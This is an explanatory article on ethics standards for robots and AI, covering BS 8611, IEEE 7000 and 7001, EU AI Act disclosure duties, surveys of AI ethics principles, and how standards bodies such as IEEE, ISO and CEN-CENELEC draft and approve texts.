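# Ethics standards for transparency and accountability in autonomous systems

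## What is an ethics standard for autonomous systems?

An ethics standard for autonomous systems is a document in which a recognised standards body turns an ethical concern about robots or artificial intelligence (AI) into guidance or requirements that engineers can apply. Typical concerns are deception, loss of privacy, and machines whose decisions nobody can trace afterwards. The British standard BS 8611, published in April 2016, was almost certainly the first such document for robots. IEEE, the international engineers' association, has since produced a series numbered from IEEE 7000. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary, so a manufacturer may ignore them unless a law, a licensing authority or a customer requires them.

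### Autonomous systems, and standards for them

"Autonomous" has a weaker meaning here than in philosophy. IEEE 7001, the standard on transparency, defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human intervention. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and gives examples, including driverless cars, drones, robot toys and assisted-living robots, as well as software with no body, such as chatbots, loan recommenders and facial recognition. Read literally, the definition might include a thermostat. IEEE addresses this in the published standard's scope, which singles out systems that could cause physical, psychological, economic or reputational harm.

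BS 0, the British standard on how to write standards, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, with rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, distinguish a standard from a benchmark by its formal stages of drafting by expert volunteers, then review, then approval. A research community can set up a benchmark by itself. By the same test, a company's own AI principles are not a standard, however detailed.

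It is harder to say what makes a standard an *ethics* standard. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist, offers a useful distinction, though his enthusiasm for these standards needs some discounting because he chaired the IEEE 7001 working group and has written much of the literature on them. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), he argued that all standards have some principle behind them: safety standards rest on the idea that products should do no harm, and even the Wi-Fi standard reflects a belief in making equipment work together. He keeps the term "explicit ethical standard" for a document that addresses clearly articulated ethical concerns and tries to remove, reduce or at the very least highlight the possible harm. Including "highlight" sets a low bar, since a document that only draws a designer's attention to a danger would meet it.

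### One demand, four kinds of document

Principles, professional codes, standards and laws differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who ignores them, though people often confuse them when discussing AI ethics. All four have included some form of the demand that a robot must not pass as human.

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, included transparency in the Principles of Robotics it issued in 2011. Under principle four, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users; instead "their machine nature should be transparent". Most people would agree with that, but it leaves nearly everything about how to comply open. A label on the robot's back might or might not be enough, and the same is true of a lifelike robot that discloses that it is a machine only when someone asks. The principle also does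 not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

A professional code binds only people who have joined the profession's society. The two codes that matter most here are those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computing profession's main society. Neither mentions robots that pass as human, so a member has to derive a rule about them from more general duties. ACM (2018) expects members to be transparent and to disclose "all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" to the appropriate parties, and treats deliberately misleading claims as violations. IEEE members agree to "strive to comply with ethical design", to be honest and realistic in stating claims, and to improve public understanding of intelligent systems.

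An engineer who scripts a telephone robot to deny being a machine would find it hard to justify that under either code. It is less clear whether the codes allow a robot with a very human face if nobody asks what it is. ACM concedes that such cases call for judgement, since its Code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

Both societies can act on a breach. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics adjudicates complaints, and IEEE overhauled its reporting and sanctions in April 2021, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). But the consequences fall on the member and don't take the robot off the market. Engineers who belong to neither society have no obligation to follow either code.

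In a technical standard, the same demand becomes a condition on the product. IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency for bystanders and the general public. Winfield and colleagues report that these levels begin with a rule other researchers had proposed as a "Turing Red Flag" law. Designers should make a system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system", and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. An assessor can test at least the second requirement in a minute by starting a conversation with the system. The rule is also broader than the original demand, because a robot dog that passed for a living dog would violate it too.

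The European Union's AI Act also makes disclosure a legal duty. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers (roughly, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market) must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the examples.

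The law is laxer than the draft standard in one respect. Article 50 probably doesn't require a boxy cleaning robot with a synthetic voice to announce that it is a machine, since this is obvious, whereas the Turing Red Flag rule would require it to identify itself every time. But the law has more force, because a provider that breaches Article 50 must answer to a public authority, while a manufacturer that fails the IEEE rule loses only the right to claim that it meets the standard.

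### What "compliant" can mean

How much that right is worth depends on the kind of standard. Winfield and Studley sort technical standards into five kinds:

- A specification sets explicit requirements. ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots, is one.
- A test method is a definitive procedure that produces a test result. ISO/TR 23482-1 does this for the safety requirements in ISO 13482.
- A practice or procedure gives instructions for performing an operation. Among the ethics standards IEEE 7000, which lays out a process for design teams, comes closest.
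- A guide offers general information or options and does not require a specific course of action.
- A definition standard fixes terminology, as ISO 8373 does for robotics.

Typically a product or an organisation can conform to a specification, a test method or a practice, but BS 8611 is a guide. It helps designers look for ethical hazards in a robot and reduce them, and Winfield notes that it is "not a code of practice". A company could write down one hazard, do nothing about it, and still not have broken any requirement, because a guide has none. A buyer therefore learns very little from a brochure that advertises a robot as "BS 8611 compliant", and would do better to ask for the risk assessment.

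IEEE 7001 consists of normative requirements, which a system must meet before anyone can claim that it complies. IEEE writes them with the word "shall", which conventionally marks an obligation in standards. The standard defines several levels of transparency for each of several groups of people. A robot might reach a high level for its users but a low one for accident investigators, so a meaningful claim of compliance has to name the level and the group.

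Certification means that an independent body gives written assurance that a product meets specific requirements. A company can also assess its own product, and Winfield expected designers to use IEEE 7001 as a toolkit for self-assessment. When a company's literature calls a product "compliant", the claim may therefore rest only on the company's own assessment.

IEEE states the type of document in its title. A "Standard" contains mandatory requirements, a "Recommended Practice" sets out the courses of action IEEE prefers, and a "Guide" suggests alternatives. The type can change during development. An early project was meant to produce a standard for wellbeing metrics for AI, but IEEE published the result in 2020 as a recommended practice, IEEE 7010.

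### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Terms such as transparency and accountability appear throughout the standards, but in ordinary use they are often not distinguished. IEEE 7001 defines transparency more narrowly than most definitions do. As Winfield and colleagues report it, transparency is the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder, which here means a person who needs to understand the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to that person.

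These conditions rule out much of what companies might offer. Giving a care home resident the robot's full source code is honest and relevant to the causes of its behavior, but she would not understand it. A friendly message on the robot's screen that gives a made-up reason is easy to understand but dishonest. A promotional film may be clear and true without explaining why the robot stopped in the doorway.

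The same standard defines explainability, which is part of transparency, as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. If the resident asks the robot why it stopped and hears that something was blocking the way, the robot has given an explanation. An investigator would also want the sensor readings. Winfield and colleagues accept that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

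Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a system's conduct and bear the consequences. IEEE (2023) lists it as a separate principle from transparency but describes the two similarly. Transparency means that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable", and accountability means that those who create and operate systems provide "an unambiguous rationale" for all decisions. This description of accountability includes the duty to explain but omits the duty to bear the consequences, which is most of what distinguishes accountability from transparency.

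Accountability in the full sense includes explaining what a system did, so it requires transparency, since nobody can explain conduct whose causes they have no means of discovering. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that accountability is "impossible" without adequate transparency. The published IEEE standard is milder, stating that without transparency, accountability and the attribution of responsibility "can be difficult". The milder wording is better if accountability means only that somebody pays. Under strict liability, which makes a producer pay for damage whether or not it was at fault, a court can order compensation without anyone learning why a robot fell on its owner.

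Transparency isn't sufficient for accountability. Suppose a care robot knocks a man over in his kitchen, and its log shows beyond doubt that it misread a depth sensor. Responsibility might lie with the firm that made the sensor, the firm that built it into the robot, or the relative who kept postponing a software update. The log is evidence, but somebody with authority has to decide who is responsible. Winfield and Studley found that in Britain there may well be nobody to do this. A personal care robot in a care home arguably comes under the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. As of 2023, the same robot in a private house had no regulatory oversight, and no agency was responsible for investigating an accident there.

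### The standards bodies and the first ten years

The IEEE Standards Association develops IEEE's standards. BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the United Kingdom's national standards body. ISO writes general international standards, and IEC writes electrotechnical ones. They run a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they also write standards at the European Commission's request to support EU law.

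BSI published *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as BS 8611, on 30 April 2016. In the same month, IEEE launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. More than 1,000 volunteers in thirteen committees worked on the initiative's discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and each committee also had to propose new standards. IEEE authorised the project that became IEEE 7000 in June 2016 and the one that became IEEE 7001 that December. By early 2019 there were fourteen such projects. Professional codes changed in the same period. IEEE's directors voted in November 2017 to add the phrases "ethical design" and "intelligent systems" to their Code, and ACM's council adopted a new Code on 22 June 2018, the first update since 1992.

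The standards themselves took longer. IEEE 7000 was published on 15 September 2021, more than five years after the project began (IEEE, 2021). IEEE 7001 has 2021 in its number because the board approved it that December, but it was published on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). By 2023, six of the fourteen projects had produced a standard. The other four standards were IEEE 7002 on data privacy, 7005 on employers' handling of data, 7007 on a formal vocabulary for ethically driven robots, and 7010 on well-being. The joint ISO and IEC committee had also adopted IEEE 7000 by a fast-track procedure, which gave it a second number, 24748-7000 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). BSI replaced BS 8611 with a new edition in March 2023. Judging by BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the changes were modest: one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks better, plus editorial corrections.

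Some of IEEE's later standards have narrower subjects. One from 2024 covers emulated empathy, in which a machine detects human feelings or simulates a response to them. A companion document followed in 2026 for general-purpose AI in the role of a partner. In July 2026, IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a list of authorised projects, included drafts on human–robot interaction, trust in robots around families and children, and generative and agentic AI in business. It also still included P7011, one of the original fourteen, on rating the trustworthiness of news sources.

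The table gives the main documents. A "P" before an IEEE number marks a project that has not yet become a standard. The table marks documents as "current" based on the issuing bodies' latest listings, which date from December 2025 for IEEE 7001, March 2026 for IEEE 7000, its ISO equivalent and BS 8611, and July 2026 for the rest. IEEE listed no open revision projects in the working groups for 7000 or 7001.

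| Number | Subject | Kind | Year | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611:2016 | Ethical design and application of robots | Guide | 2016 | Withdrawn; 2023 edition replaces it |
| BS 8611:2023 | Ethical design and application of robots | Guide | 2023 | Current (revised edition) |
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Process for addressing ethical concerns during system design | Standard (process requirements) | 2021 | Current |
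| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 | IEEE 7000 as an international standard | Standard (process requirements) | 2022 | Current |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Standard (requirements) | 2022 | Current |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy | Standard (requirements) | 2024 | Current |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | Machine-readable personal privacy terms | Standard (requirements) | 2025 | Current |
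| IEEE 3119-2025 | Procurement of AI and automated decision systems | Standard (requirements) | 2025 | Current |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in partner-based general-purpose AI | Recommended practice | 2026 | Current |
| IEEE P7017 | Design and governance of human–robot interaction | Recommended practice | – | Draft |
| IEEE P7022 | Trustworthy generative and agentic AI in enterprise applications | Standard (requirements) | – | Draft |
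| IEEE P7027 | Safety and trust in human–robot relationships at home, in education and around children | Recommended practice | – | Draft |

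## Do the bodies that set principles agree with one another?

The bodies that write ethical principles for robots and AI mostly list the same ones, but they ask for different things under the same names. These differences carry over into the standards, which take much of their ethical content from such lists. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) report in *Principles of Robotics* that BS 8611 incorporates the five rules they drafted for Britain's research councils. IEEE 7001 grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, an IEEE discussion document that asked how to ensure that autonomous systems are transparent and, according to Winfield, recommended a new standard. A manufacturer that meets one body's requirements for transparency often doesn't meet the others'.

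### The documents

The British rules are the oldest. A group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted them at a retreat in September 2010, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) put them online the next year. They are short and are written for the people who design, sell and use robots. Boden and colleagues reject Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws partly because those laws are addressed to robots "as if they were people". *Ethically Aligned Design* is much longer. Its second edition contains more than 100 issues and recommendations, on subjects from personal data to autonomous weapons.

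Governments took up the subject later. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, followed a month later with its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles. The OECD revised them in 2024 with generative AI in mind. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation with ten principles in 2021. In 2022, ISO and IEC published TR 24368, a technical report that surveys ethical and societal concerns about AI and sets no requirements. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike the other documents, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it.

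### Three demands under one word

A robot at a clinic's reception desk might ask patients about their symptoms, take their temperature and sort them into a queue. It might then put a woman with chest pain last.

The British rule on transparency doesn't help someone dealing with a plastic machine with a screen. Such a machine is plainly not a nurse, and the legal wording of rule four requires little more than that its machine nature be plain. Boden and colleagues explain that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it is, and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggest a visible bar code or a public register. They also admit that this was the hardest rule to express, and the two versions they printed don't quite match. In the version for general readers, they omit the word "transparent" and tell makers not to exploit vulnerable users through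 "the illusion of emotions and intent".

IEEE's principle is that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable. An engineer with access to the robot's records could find out whether it misheard the word "chest" or applied a bad rule for ranking symptoms. That would be valuable for the next patient, but it would help this one only if somebody also gave her the finding and a way to act on it.

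The OECD text comes closest to what the woman needs. It calls for information about what AI systems can and cannot do, whether a person is dealing with one, and the data, factors or logic behind an output. It also calls for information that lets people adversely affected by a system challenge its output. The qualification "where feasible and useful" applies to the explanation but not to the information for a challenge, which is odd because she would find it hard to contest a ranking that nobody could explain to her.

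The EU expert group divides the topic differently again. Winfield and colleagues report that it treats transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The group puts redress for people harmed under a separate heading, accountability. Both the group and the OECD want traceability, but the OECD moved its text on it to accountability in its 2024 revision.

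A robot can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. A lifelike android might keep flawless logs while passing as human, and a clinic might let a doctor overrule a queue whose order no engineer can explain. A manufacturer could also meet all three demands, so the documents differ on this point without contradicting one another. Winfield and colleagues are fairly untroubled by the variety. They complain that each body gives its own vague definition, but they doubt that any ethical value could have a universally accepted one. IEEE 7001 therefore gives its own working definition.

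### Who answers, for what and to whom

The EPSRC rules are the most definite on accountability. Boden and colleagues hold that "a robot is never legally responsible for anything", and that when one breaks the law, legal and moral responsibility falls on one or more people, who might include the designer, the owner or the user. The practical difficulty is finding the right person. The group thought robots should have a registered keeper, as every car in Britain does. A register, or a searchable online licence for each robot, would give an injured person "a place to start", but it would not settle who was at fault, since the designer and user might share the blame.

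The OECD spreads responsibility over "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. They are to apply the principles "according to their respective roles". This is sensible for a product with several makers. But in the clinic, the company that trained the model, the company that built the robot and the clinic itself are all AI actors, and the principle gives no way to tell which one owes the woman an answer, whereas the British register would at least provide a name.

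The table compares the documents. Words in quotation marks come directly from the documents, and the OECD entry follows the 2024 text. The table omits ISO/IEC TR 24368 because it describes concerns but sets no requirements.

| Document | What it wants under transparency | Who is responsible | For what | Before whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC rules, from Boden and colleagues | "machine nature should be transparent" | Always humans: designer, maker, owner or user | Damage or lawbreaking by a robot | The law; a register would help an injured person find the right human |
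| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | The basis of a decision "should always be discoverable" | Those who create and operate systems | "an unambiguous rationale" for all decisions | The principle names nobody |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Traceability, explainability, communication | Those who develop, deploy or use the system | The system and its outcomes, including harm | Internal or external auditors; people owed redress |
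| OECD principles | Information to understand an output and "challenge" it | "AI actors", each according to role | Proper functioning and respect for the other principles | The principle names no authority |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Knowing when AI informs a decision, and the reasons for it | AI actors, each according to role | Decisions and actions based on an AI system | Oversight and audit mechanisms, for states to set up |
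| Council of Europe convention | Notice that one is dealing with AI; enough information to contest a decision | States that ratify it | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Other parties to the treaty; oversight bodies at home |

The last column is the weakest because accountability normally means answering to somebody, and two of the six documents name nobody in the principle itself. The convention fills this gap for states, but a patient would still depend on what her own country had done to implement it.

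### What the surveys counted

People who speak of a global consensus on AI ethics usually have in mind a survey that Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published in September 2019. Winfield and colleagues, for example, open their account of IEEE 7001 with it. No database of ethics guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues went through four web pages that collected links to such documents, ran Google searches on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up the references in the documents they found. They added new documents until 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or something close to it in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be available in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

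Two researchers coded the remaining 84 documents by hand, labeling each relevant passage, and then grouped the labels about ethics under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The least common were sustainability with 14, dignity with 13 and solidarity with 6.

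People often quote the figure of 73 without explaining what was counted. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure, among other things. The sample includes the EPSRC rules, whose requirement that a machine should look like a machine counts towards the same total as a requirement to disclose source code. The 84 documents also aren't all independent, since they include two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design* and three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute.

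Jobin and colleagues reported "substantive divergence" over how the documents interpret each principle, why it matters, whom or what it concerns, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, for instance, most proposals for audits came from data-protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider examine the system, whereas a company can usually build and judge a technical solution by itself.

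The documents split more sharply on responsibility. Most place it on people, as the EPSRC does, but *The Ethics of Code*, from the software company Sage, extends accountability to algorithms. The survey counts both documents as supporting responsibility, although they directly contradict each other on who may bear it.

Later surveys reported different totals but similar overall findings. The Council of Europe (2020) published a review by Ienca and Vayena of 116 documents. They found growing agreement on the same five leading principles but, again, no principle that all the documents shared. They wrote that the guidelines "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

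The largest update, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members read the documents and sorted their contents into 17 groups of principles, and one person then reviewed all the classifications. The top five principles resembled those in the earlier surveys, except that they included reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of the documents. Governments stressed transparency most (89.5% of their documents), while companies stressed reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups stressed fairness (88.2%).

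How often transparency appears depends heavily on which documents are sampled. Among other surveys that Corrêa and colleagues summarise, one of 36 documents found it in 94% of them, and one of 21 found it in 68%. Its ranking has also changed over time. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in documents from 2014, but by 2018 it was the leading concern. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same survey, conjectures that this is because research on interpretable machine learning already had some results, and people are more comfortable expressing concern about a problem they have some idea how to solve. The ranking may therefore be a poor measure of moral importance.

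The 2023 survey is also less of an update than its date suggests. Nearly two thirds of its documents come from 2017 to 2019, the same burst of publishing that Jobin and colleagues studied while it was under way. It therefore offers little evidence of what institutions have asked for since chatbots and other generative systems became widespread. Its authors think the rise of generative AI has made much of the guidelines' discussion outdated, because so few of the guidelines dealt with truthfulness.

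### Is the consensus real?

Joanna Bryson, who helped write the British rules, makes about the strongest claim for convergence in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) and later remarks on the OECD text. She maintains that the OECD's five principles are the same as the five British ones, in a slightly different order, and points out that China accepted them through the G20. At Osaka in June 2019, the G20's leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text.

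The British and OECD lists match on four of five topics: respect for law and rights, safety and security, transparency, and accountability. In the remaining pair, the first British rule says that nobody should design robots as weapons except for national security, whereas the OECD's first principle is about inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability. Bryson acknowledges the difference over weapons and attributes it to Britain's freedom, as a sovereign state, to discuss them. The two principles on transparency also differ in content, despite sharing a topic. Still, the overlap is real, given that a mixed British group drafted one list at a retreat in 2010 and governments adopted the other in 2019. Winfield found much the same overlap in an informal survey of ten sets of principles in 2017, although he and Bryson both helped to write one of those sets.

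Agreement on topics is useful because it gives countries that would never accept one another's laws a common list to start from, and shows a standards committee which topics it must cover. The philosopher Elizabeth Seger, whose defence Corrêa and colleagues discuss, regards principles as a starting point for debates about regulation, through which a society can bring its own context into new rules. On this view, the principles can be vague because the detail is supposed to come later and from elsewhere.

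Critics reply that vagueness produces the agreement. Corrêa and colleagues compare two corporate documents. The Chinese company Tencent's framework promises algorithmic audits and a "right to know" about a system's purpose, function, limits and impact. The consultancy PwC's guide says people should be able to "look under the hood" at models and data, with explanations suited to regulators, data scientists or consumers. Both count as support for transparency, but only Tencent's text mentions audits, and only PwC's allows for the fact that an explanation for an engineer may be useless to a customer. Corrêa and colleagues add that PwC's version creates no duty to explain. That seems a little harsh, since PwC says people "must be enabled" to look, though it doesn't say who must enable them.

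On privacy, the bodies disagree in substance as well as emphasis. A survey cited by Corrêa and colleagues found that a 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI might gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper wanted the public to learn enough to consent effectively. If both positions count as respect for privacy, the term rules out very little.

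In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) review the governance literature and find fairness, transparency and accountability throughout, along with repeated complaints that proposals are too abstract to carry out. They note that scholars still dispute what accountability means. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents they reviewed as soft law, guidance without legal obligation. The 2022 version of their study reports that 27% of the documents offered practical tools, while the 2023 version reports 2% for a sample of the same size, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

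The critics can overstate the disagreement, because many of the differences are simply omissions. A company could adopt both Tencent's audits and PwC's tailored explanations without violating either set of principles. Conflicts between principles are harder to resolve, and a shared list doesn't help. Jobin and colleagues note that larger and more varied datasets may make a system less biased, but collecting them may reduce people's control over their own data. Transparency can also create risks. The EPSRC group generally favoured open-source software, but wondered what would happen if amateur hackers got hold of code that could move a robot. Two bodies with identical lists could resolve either conflict in opposite ways. The bodies therefore agree on which issues to address, but their agreement gives little guidance on what to build.

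### Who took part

The word "global" is also questionable because some regions are barely represented. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, 21 came from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom and 19 from the EU and its member states. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. Corrêa and colleagues, a team based mainly in Brazil, looked harder but found only one African document and seven from Latin America among their 200, compared with 58 from the United States. China supplied 11 and India about one.

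Some of this results from how the surveys searched. Neither the 2019 survey nor the published version of the 2023 one covered documents available only in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. Corrêa and colleagues also suspect that looking for "guidelines" misses work that takes other forms. They cite a review by Kiemde and Kora, which found that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy and that Mauritius had a national AI strategy. Regions missing from the surveys may have produced plenty of work on AI ethics, but the surveys can't show that it agrees with the documents they cover.

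The gap may have affected what the lists contain as well as who wrote them. Solidarity came last in the 2019 count, but societies that put the community before the individual might have ranked it much higher. These surveys include too few documents from outside the rich countries to tell.

China is a partial exception, because there is some evidence of what its scholars read. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 mentioned the EU's data-protection regulation, 40 the EU expert group's guidelines, 37 Asimov's three laws, and 21 China's own governance principles for AI. European texts evidently reach Chinese scholars, but scholars may cite a text to criticise it, and China has since issued its own ethics guidelines for robots.

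UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is the best answer to the charge of exclusion, because the 193 member states that adopted it included nearly every country in Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, the EU, the OECD and the G20 had already settled on much of the vocabulary by then.

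## Who writes the standards, and how?

Governments adopted the OECD's and UNESCO's principles, but committees of volunteers write the technical standards. The standards bodies don't pay these volunteers, but many have employers who do, and those employers may sell products that the standard will cover. IEEE lets individual experts vote on the result. At ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, countries vote through their national standards bodies.

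### An IEEE standard from start to finish

IEEE 7001 took a little over five years from authorisation to publication. It began with a project authorisation request, a form that gives the title, scope and purpose of a proposed standard and names the IEEE committee that will sponsor it. IEEE lists the Vehicular Technology Society's committee on intelligent transport as the sponsor and a robotics committee as joint sponsor, although the standard also covers chatbots and loan recommenders. An authorisation ordinarily lasts four years, so a project that takes five needs an extension.

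The working group then writes the draft. Anyone with relevant knowledge can usually join, and members take part as individuals even when a company pays for their time. When members think the draft is ready, it goes to a separate balloting group, which may include many people who never attended a meeting. IEEE sorts these voters by interest, such as producers, users and academics, and checks that no single interest dominates.

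For a draft to pass the ballot, at least 75% of the balloting group must return a vote, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. Abstentions count as returned votes but not towards the approval rate, and they must stay below 30% of the votes returned. In a group of 80, for example, 60 people might return votes, with 38 in favour, 12 against and 10 abstaining. The draft would pass even though fewer than half the group had endorsed it.

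A voter who disapproves has to say what change would satisfy them. The drafters must respond to every comment and give a reason for any they reject. They then send the changed text and the unresolved objections back to the whole balloting group, whose members can change their votes. This can take several rounds. Finally, IEEE's standards board checks that the group followed the rules, but it doesn't judge whether the ethics are good.

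IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, and a balloting group can vote to withdraw it sooner. The board approved IEEE 7001 in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, but the standard could stay unchanged until the end of 2031.

### Where countries vote

At ISO and IEC, national bodies nominate the experts who write a draft, then comment and vote on it as it develops. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A small country's vote counts as much as China's or the United States'. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years.

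A company has no vote under this system, but it can sit on the national committee that decides its country's vote. A multinational can join committees in several countries where it has offices.

In Britain, BSI runs the national committees, whose members come from organisations such as trade associations, professional institutions, consumer groups and government departments. To produce a purely British standard such as BS 8611, a committee publishes a draft for public comment and then settles the text by agreement, normally without counting votes. The committees also decide the British position on ISO, IEC and European drafts.

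CEN and CENELEC describe their procedure in a statement that the European Commission attached to its 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, under rules that take account of countries' populations, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result. The outcome binds national bodies more tightly than at ISO, because each must adopt the European standard as its own and withdraw any conflicting national standard, even if it voted against the European one.

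### What consensus does to a text

All these bodies say they work by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest, after a process that tries to take every view into account. A committee can approve a standard without unanimity, but only after it has dealt with any objections.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that one draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments from within the standards system, and one on quality management more than 1,100. Such comments can improve a draft because they come from people who will have to apply the standard and who notice when a test can't be carried out or two clauses conflict.

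They can also weaken it. The easiest way to end a sustained objection is often to make the clause vaguer, move it to an annex or change "shall" to "should", which lets a manufacturer ignore it and still comply. Outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened. For instance, the committee working on risk management moved a catalogue of risks from the draft into a separate document. This might make the catalogue easier to update, or it might mean that fewer companies read it.

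When a European standard supports a law, the Commission also reviews the text before giving it legal effect. Its checklist covers the typical faults of a compromise. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the text should set conditions for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the drafts fitted together, and their structure and scope.

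Agreement among voters doesn't guarantee that a standard suits a given purpose, either. European national bodies voted 21 to none, with 5 abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. But the Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. Both judgements can be right, since a standard may help a company run its affairs without protecting the people the Act is meant to protect.

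### The late drafts of JTC 21

The committee in these examples is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write European standards on AI. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked for standards to support the coming AI Act, and in 2025 amended the request to match the Act's final requirements for high-risk systems. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote on them.

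The work fell behind schedule, and by September 2025 the committee was only beginning to go through the 1,300 comments on risk management. It had also split its draft on trustworthiness in two because the parts on human oversight, transparency and logging were well ahead of those on accuracy and robustness. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

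In mid-October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards, which oversee all their committees, asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the decision as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

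Several members of JTC 21 objected that the decision could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The accelerated drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias in high-risk systems, subjects on which consensus was proving particularly difficult. These subjects also involve judgements that engineering can't settle, such as how large a difference in error rates between groups of people is acceptable. A small group may well write faster on such subjects because fewer people are there to disagree.

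CEN and CENELEC replied that the process remained open, since the working groups could still comment and anyone could take part in the enquiry. They said they had also consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. This reasonably answers a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about consensus. Normally a national body can support a draft at the enquiry, attach its criticisms, and see how the committee has responded before the formal vote. Under the accelerated procedure, a country that dislikes one clause has to oppose the whole draft or accept the clause until the next version. By then, companies will have built their compliance systems around the first version and will have good reason to resist changing it.

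The boards had a strong reason to hurry. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without the standards meant to explain how. The members' case would be stronger if they had shown that the ordinary procedure could have been fast enough.

### Who sits on the committee

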